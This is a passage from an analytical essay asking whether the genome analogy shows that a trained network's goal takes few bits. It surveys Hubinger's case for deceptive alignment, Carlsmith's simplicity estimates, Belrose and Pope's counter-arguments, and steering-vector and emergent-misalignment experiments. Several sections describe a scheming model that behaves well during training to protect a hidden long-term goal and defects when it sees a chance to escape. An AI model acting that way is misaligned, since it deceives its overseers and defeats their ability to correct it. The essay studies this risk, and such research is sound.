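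The choice between these mappings greatly affects the forecast. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's median based on a single lifetime was about $10^{28}$ operations. Ten to a hundred lifetimes would require $10^{29}$ to $10^{30}$, at least a thousand times less than the genome anchor. Neither calculation estimates the size of a goal. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) finds that most of the assumptions Cotra's contemporaries challenged have held up, but that her forecast for human-level AI, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The forecast gave the genome anchor so little weight that its failure hardly tests that anchor.

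### Is evolution a poor model of training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against using evolution to predict how AI will develop. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods for controlling it stop working. Some people support this prediction by pointing out that evolution built the human brain slowly and humans then advanced far faster than evolution could.

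Pope explains the human case by culture, which lets some of what people learn survive their deaths. Without culture, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes remain. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

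AI developers put most of their computing power into one large network and keep its weights. Unlike evolution, they don't train millions of learners from scratch for billions of steps each, delete them all and then slightly adjust the starting code. Pope therefore sees no similar store of wasted learning for an AI to suddenly unlock. He does think AI progress could speed up for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

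In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls it "quite a leap" for Pope to conclude that if the cause of the human jump doesn't apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most comparisons with past events. A defender of Pope in the same discussion returns to his example of a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, where other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions, however similar the cars look.

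Another critic disputes Pope's account of evolution because animals already passed information to their young outside the genome, including through imitation and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. If these channels had spare capacity, sudden human progress may have come from a particular discovery, such as symbolic language, and AI might make a similar discovery. A defender of Pope replied that without language, none of these channels could carry much general knowledge about the world. This dispute matters more for forecasts of sudden AI progress than for the comparison between code sizes. Both sides can agree that gradient descent doesn't have to pass what it learns through a genome.

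Pope also applies the difference to values. *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* discusses people's use of contraception, even though evolution selected their ancestors for having descendants. According to a summary of his argument, evolution couldn't directly reward people for caring about genetic fitness because ancestral humans had no such concept. Modern AI systems do encounter human values in their training data, which removes one obstacle, although a network can represent a value without acting on it.

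In a later comment, Pope adds that a training method with access to a network's internals controls it better than one that can only select among finished systems, even if the person using the method doesn't understand the network. This is a reason to expect training to be more precise than evolution, but it doesn't ensure that the error that training reduces matches what the developer wants.

### Choosing a mapping

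Different versions of the genome analogy need different counterparts.

| Claim about people | Best counterpart of the genome | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A short code cannot list what the brain learns | Source code | Developers have no fixed limit on the length of the code or reward |
| Small drives lead to complicated values | Source code, if rewards do most of the training | Language models get much of their behaviour by imitation |
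| Animals inherit many skills | Pretrained weights | The weights pass on without compression |
| Values are short pointers into learned concepts | Written specification | The concepts come before the specification |

Combining rows can make the argument look stronger than it is. The source code is short, and a pretrained network has a rich world model, but the code used at the start of pretraining doesn't point to anything in that model. The document can point to things in it, but didn't build the network. In a person, the same genome both sets up the learner and supplies the drives.

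The Steering Subsystem has no close counterpart in a language model. It sends signals throughout life and has its own senses. Marblestone describes in Asterisk how the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene. A network usually receives reward only during training, often as one number for a whole answer, whereas Byrnes's theory has many separate signals.

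Drives also influence what a child learns about, while a network in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next. A commenter on Pope's essay compares pretraining to spending a week reading AI papers in random order, at exactly one second per word. Someone free to skip ahead, reread a difficult page or stop and think would learn much more. This freedom lets a person's interests shape her world model. The developer's choice of text can similarly shape a language model's world model, but the network's own preferences have little influence on this process.

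Byrnes calls language models "officially off-topic" for his series. He expects a future kind of AI that keeps learning from rewards as it acts, and his picture of the brain would apply to that AI. Its programmers could choose its "childhood environment", but not everything it later encountered in the real world. Marblestone notes that many AI researchers think large language models may not need to learn continually. If those researchers are right, he says, we can't learn much about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain.

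## What does the analogy show about the complexity of a trained network's goal?

By analogy with people, a trained network's goal $G$ should be short compared with its learned knowledge $W$. Some AI safety researchers also expect training to favour goals that take few bits to specify. This worries them because the shortest goal may not be the one the developers wanted.

### Splitting a model into three parts

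Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He divides a model $M$ into a world model $W$, an optimisation procedure $O$ that searches for ways to achieve things, and a goal $G$. The complexity of the model is then roughly

$$K(M) \approx K(W) + K(O) + K(G)$$

Hubinger expects conclusions from this simple picture to carry over to real networks, though he doesn't claim that real networks divide this neatly. He compares three kinds of model, all of which understand what the developers want and behave perfectly during training. He names them after Christ, who wants the same things as God; Martin Luther, who takes his instructions from the Bible; and Blaise Pascal, who behaves well for fear of punishment.

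| Name | Why the model behaves well in training | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Christ | It wants exactly what the developers want | The developers' whole objective |
| Luther | It wants whatever a certain source specifies, such as one person's instructions | A pointer that always leads to that objective |
| Pascal | It wants something else in the long term, and good behaviour now will let it pursue that later | The simplest possible long-term goal |

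Pascal's case is *deceptive alignment*, which other writers call *scheming*. All three models need to understand the world and plan well, so Hubinger assumes that $K(W)$ and $K(O)$ are about the same for each and compares only the goals. The deceptive model could have a goal as simple as getting gold coins. While running, it infers what the developers want from the information it has about them, which takes extra computation but no extra space in the weights. Hubinger concludes that if the developers' objective is complicated enough, the deceptive model has the shortest description.

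He also thinks a good pointer is harder to specify than it looks. "The first thing I see" is a very short pointer to a duckling's mother, but it can pick out the wrong thing, as it did for the goslings that imprinted on boots, and ruling out such mistakes takes more bits.

### Why the intended goal can be cheap too

Robert Kirk, in a reply to Hubinger, objected that a deceptive model needs its own way of referring to the developers' objective, because it has to make plans that satisfy it. If its world model contains that objective as a concept, an honest model could use the same concept as its goal. The comparison should therefore use the conditional complexity of the goal:

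$$K(M) \approx K(W) + K(O|W) + K(G|W,O)$$

In a world model with a million concepts, "gold coins" and "what the developers want" would each cost about 20 bits.

Hubinger's point about computation suggests an answer. The deceptive model may not store the developers' objective, but work it out each time from more basic knowledge. An honest model would then have no stored concept to point to, but it could run the same calculation and take the result as its goal. Specifying which result to use would take only a few bits. A network that has learned to predict huge amounts of human writing probably stores concepts such as honesty and helpfulness anyway.

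Kirk also doubted that a long-term goal requires almost nothing extra. If training has taught a model to start wrapping up its answer when a task is nearly over, for example, that aim has no obvious long-term version. The model also needs some concept of the distant future before any of its goals can refer to it.

A goal takes little information to specify if it points to a concept the network already has. This applies to the intended goal as well as to gold coins, paperclips and everything else the network has a concept of, so it doesn't favour bad goals in particular.

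### How much could a simpler goal save?

Joe Carlsmith, another AI safety researcher, tried to quantify this in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He measures simplicity mainly by how many weights a network uses for a task. He prefers this to the length of a program for the same task because program length depends on the programming language, while a network has a limited number of weights.

He starts with the cost of storing a concept from scratch. Suppose a network has a trillion weights, uses at most 1% of them for concepts about as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average cost per concept is then at most

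$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6 \text{ weights}$$

Storing a goal in only one weight would take at most 999,999 fewer weights than storing honesty in full, a difference of about a millionth of the network.

But an honest network and a deceptive one both need to understand honesty, so Carlsmith thinks the real saving is even smaller. Suppose the network has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion. A 50-bit address can pick out any of them. If each bit takes one weight and the intended goal has an address of average length, pointing to it takes at most 50 more weights than pointing to the simplest alternative, which is one part in 20 billion of the network.

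Carlsmith isn't sure that complicated concepts need longer addresses. His example is *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of beauty that is imperfect and impermanent. The concept of wabi-sabi is probably harder to learn than the concept of pleasure, but once a network has both, pursuing one might take no more weights than pursuing the other. The addresses would differ in length if the network stored its concepts in something like a numbered list, with the simplest first. If pleasure were entry 15 and wabi-sabi were entry 125,355, their addresses would take about 4 and 17 bits. Carlsmith offers this list as an illustration and doubts that anyone should rely on it.

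### A small share can still mean long odds

Fifty weights out of a trillion sounds like nothing, but whether it matters depends on how training comes to prefer simple things.

In the explanation that Carlsmith finds most compelling, a simpler algorithm improves the network's performance by freeing weights for other uses. In that case the share is the right measure. Fifty spare weights would hardly improve performance, so training would barely favor the simpler goal.

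Simplicity could instead act as a *prior*, a set of probabilities that applies before any training data come in. Suppose a goal's probability halves with every extra bit. The odds between two goals are then

$$\frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)} = 2^{\,K(G_2|W) - K(G_1|W)}$$

The formula no longer includes the size of the world model. A goal that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more likely, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion.

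The table applies this to a network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ bits in all. Networks often represent a concept as a *direction*, a list with one number for each value that a layer passes on. The table's last row allows for this, since networks don't number their concepts. With 4,096 values and 8 bits per number, a direction takes 32,768 bits.

| Difference between two goals | Extra bits | Share of the network | Odds under the prior |
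|---|---|---|---|
| Wabi-sabi instead of pleasure, in Carlsmith's list | 13 | 8 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | 8,000 to 1 |
| One address among a million concepts | 20 | 1.25 × 10<sup>-11</sup> | 1 million to 1 |
| One address among 2<sup>50</sup> concepts | 50 | 3 × 10<sup>-11</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> to 1 |
| One full direction | 32,768 | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 10<sup>9,864</sup> to 1 |

These odds apply only when one goal needs the extra bits and the other doesn't. If both goals need a 20-bit address, or both need a full direction, the odds between them are even.

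Hubinger expresses how strongly training favours the deceptive model in bits, and describes developers as being that many bits "underwater". At 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in the deceptive model's favour, and he thinks a fairly simple measure, such as combining several models, might overcome them. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training from scratch. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

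### Does gradient descent follow such a prior?

The evidence that training favours simplicity is mostly about *functions*, the rules that turn a network's inputs into outputs. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard, who reports that networks with random weights compute simple functions more often than complicated ones. Mingard connects this with a theoretical result called the Levin bound. For a function $f$,

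$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $f$. This is only an upper limit. Complicated functions have to be rare, but a simple function could be rare too.

A gap as small as 20 bits can also depend on the description language, because a translator between two languages could easily be longer than that. "Gold coins" might be 20 bits shorter than "honesty" in one language and 20 bits longer in another. Nobody knows which language the network's training effectively uses, so nobody can use such a gap to predict million-to-one odds.

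Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound may be close to trivial, because one could define simple functions as those that random weights often produce. He finds the experiments more convincing, since they measure simplicity independently of the network.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), show how far training is from choosing at random. In one of their examples, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, yet the network learned to solve new problems. In another experiment, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary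 way scored 98.5%, although weight settings that did badly on new data were often close to the one training found.

Training clearly has strong biases that help networks find real patterns, but it doesn't follow that training favours simple goals. As Carlsmith notes, a bias towards simplicity may help a network because simple theories of the world are often true. But unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for the same bias to find. He also considers what would happen if training chose the shortest goal regardless of how the network got there. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, a network that had only ever collected gold coins in training should end up with that goal. He is sceptical of this, and most stories about deceptive AI involve a goal with some connection to the training. Training may make certain concepts easier to adopt as goals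 by using them a lot, but the developers' objective would get the same advantage.

Belrose and Pope add that "simple" can come to mean only "likely", and then it can't be used to work out what is likely. They also think a known bias counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to behave very differently after a subtle sign that it could escape.

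*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares choosing a random goal to Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle in geometry. The puzzle concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, the probability that a random goal has some property depends on how the goal is chosen.

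A commenter replied that almost any reasonable way of choosing goals would make friendly ones rare, unless someone built in a lot of specific information to favour them. The essay's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs, because it selected for legs. He thinks nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours friendly goals as strongly.

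Training data can also outweigh a prior. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant recalled an experiment in which a program had to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the program learned to go right instead of finding the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Suppose "go right" is 20 bits simpler than "get the coin" and a program that goes right still reaches a moved coin half of the time. Its chance of reaching twenty moved coins in a row is about one in a million, which cancels the 20-bit advantage. If the coin moves in 2% of games, it takes about 1,000 games to get twenty moved coins.

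Another participant pointed out that a deceptive model would escape this test. It would collect every coin during training, because that is the best way to protect its real goal. The 20 bits would remain no matter how many games it played. He added that the program in the video game was nowhere near capable of such a plan.

### What if the network has no separate goal?

The formulas so far assume that a model has a goal that one could replace without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope reject this belief, which they call *goal realism*. In their view, a network learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and people may then call the overall pattern a goal because that is a convenient summary. $K(G|W)$ would measure the length of an observer's summary, and describing the habits that don't fit it could take many more bits, as it could for a person's values in shard theory.

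They think a separate goal would be wasteful. A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information that its present goal doesn't require, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task than by assembling it from reusable parts.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit goal inside a system might not determine what the system does. They imagine a hospital computer that asks a language model for $N$ plans for an operation, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. One could say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. Even with an enormous $N$, they expect it to choose a plan that exploits a quirk of the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The goal of avoiding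 lawsuits doesn't describe which plans the language model suggests or the mistakes in the scores, and the system's behaviour depends on both.

The example is persuasive for a scorer that has only learned to tell past plans apart, but less so for a planner that understands its goal. Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister by train. When a strike stops the trains, she tries the bus, and when the bus is full, she asks a friend for a lift. Her goal explains all three choices, and without it an observer would need a separate rule for every possible obstacle. A network that adapted in this way would have a goal in a useful sense, however its weights were arranged. One reviewer of the essay called the attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism", though he agreed that careless counting arguments would wrongly imply that networks never generalise.

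Another reply defended the simplicity argument as a form of counting. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing specifies the rest, whatever random bits follow become the goal. If the blank is 20 bits long, about a million fillings give some goal and only one gives helpfulness. The intended goal can therefore be unlikely even when the pointers to all goals are equally long, because each rival is no more probable than helpfulness but the rivals together are far more probable. However, the reply assumes that the network has a blank to fill, which Belrose and Pope deny.

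The people who use the three-part picture don't defend it very strongly. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, and that this reasoning might take extra weights. Hubinger, when asked where people fit into his scheme, said they were probably a mixture. He thought people do deceive their own reward circuitry to some extent, and he mentioned antidepressants as a sign that they will modify it if they can. If human motivation is a mixture, it is an awkward model for a network with one short goal.

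### Changing behaviour with a single direction

Experiments on trained networks give a better idea of how much information a pointer might require. A layer's *activations* are the values it passes on. Researchers can steer a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it is running, without changing any weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes how to find a direction for talking like a pirate. Researchers prepare 100 pairs of prompts, adding the words "respond in pirate speak" to one prompt in each pair. They then subtract the average activations for the ordinary prompts from the average for the pirate ones.

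Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. A common method called *LoRA* leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives the formula. For a table of weights $T$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, the new table is

$$T' = T + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the *rank* of the correction, which contains $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. With 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, they take 16 kilobytes.

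*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what these corrections do in language models that draw broad conclusions from narrow training. The researchers recorded what a correction added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then compared every pair of these 40 additions. In nearly every pair, the two additions lay along almost the same line. So the correction mostly added one direction, even on text unrelated to the training.

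Some broad changes in character also seem to depend on directions. In *emergent misalignment*, a model that has learned something narrow and bad, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in other ways too. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied this in four families of language model and found directions in each that specifically influenced the bad behaviour. Directions translated from one model into another often changed the second model's behaviour, but no more specifically than other directions did, so a direction's specific effect seems to depend on the model it came from. The models were small, with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the study used only insecure code.

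*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the helpful character that language models adopt by default to a single direction. It calls a model's position along this direction "somewhat fragile", because certain prompts, and even some natural conversations, can move the model away from the assistant end.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) has the clearest numbers, although it concerns image generators. The researchers studied one model trained by reinforcement learning to make images people prefer, and another trained to produce legible text in images. They tried to reproduce each change by adding fixed directions to the activations of the model from before reinforcement learning. This closed 88.4% of the gap between the original and trained models' step-by-step outputs for preferred images, and 68.9% for legible text. The directions also raised the preference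 score by 1.4 points, while random directions of the same strength lowered it by 4.7.

### What a small change measures

A direction with 4,096 numbers at 8 bits each takes 4 kilobytes, and even this is more than necessary. Anyone who already has the weights could recompute the pirate direction from the prompts. If each pair of prompts takes 60 characters to write down, all 100 pairs take about 12,000 bits, plus a short program to do the subtraction. A rough direction may also be good enough. In $d$ dimensions, specifying a direction to within an angle $\theta$ takes about

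$$-(d-1)\log_2 \sin\theta \text{ bits}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 850 bits for an accuracy of 60 degrees and 4,900 bits for 26 degrees.

All of these figures are limits on $K(\text{change}|\text{weights})$, the information needed to change a model's behaviour given its trained weights. This differs from $K(G|W)$, because the trained weights contain the model's existing habits and aims as well as its knowledge. A small change may only adjust something large already present, just as a few genes can lengthen a mouse's burrow without containing the instructions for digging.

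Talking like a pirate is also a disposition rather than a goal. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would have to block its usual way of getting a result and see whether it finds another way to get it, as the woman did when the trains stopped. The experiments above measure how a model's output changes and don't test for this.

Small changes to a network can affect its skills as well as its motivation. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) used LoRA to adapt models to ten tasks, one at a time. Rank-1 corrections gave average accuracies between 62% and 83%, and raising the rank to 4 or 8 brought no consistent improvement. If a few thousand numbers can improve a model's performance on a task, then being able to change its character with a few thousand numbers doesn't show that character is simpler than skill. In both cases, the change may work by bringing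 out something the model had already learned.

Small changes can also have large side effects. In the same study, corrections aimed at a test of resistance to harmful requests lowered average accuracy across eleven tasks by 36 to 73 percentage points, while corrections aimed at school mathematics lowered it by 7 points at most. Changing one disposition without side effects could take many more bits than changing it with them.

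### What the comparison with the genome adds

| Claim about a trained network | What the analogy does for it |
|---|---|
| A goal could take few bits compared with the network's knowledge | Shows that this is possible |
| If the network has a goal that its own concepts describe well, that goal is cheap to specify | Makes this more likely |
| The network has one separate goal | Leaves this open |
| Training favours goals with short descriptions | Leaves this open |
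| The intended goal takes more bits than its rivals | Leaves this open |

People's values probably take far fewer bits than their knowledge, even if we use the 10-megabyte estimate of their likes and wants. It's reasonable to expect something similar in a network that has both rich concepts and a goal. But the experiments with directions are better evidence of how many bits a pointer takes in a network, because they were done on networks and don't depend on choosing a counterpart for the genome.

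The analogy does not answer the questions that matter most for the argument about deceptive AI. In a prior over goals, the odds between two goals depend on the difference in their lengths, but the human evidence gives only a rough estimate of total length. Adding a thousand bits to the estimated length of every pointer, or subtracting them, would not change the odds between honesty and gold coins.
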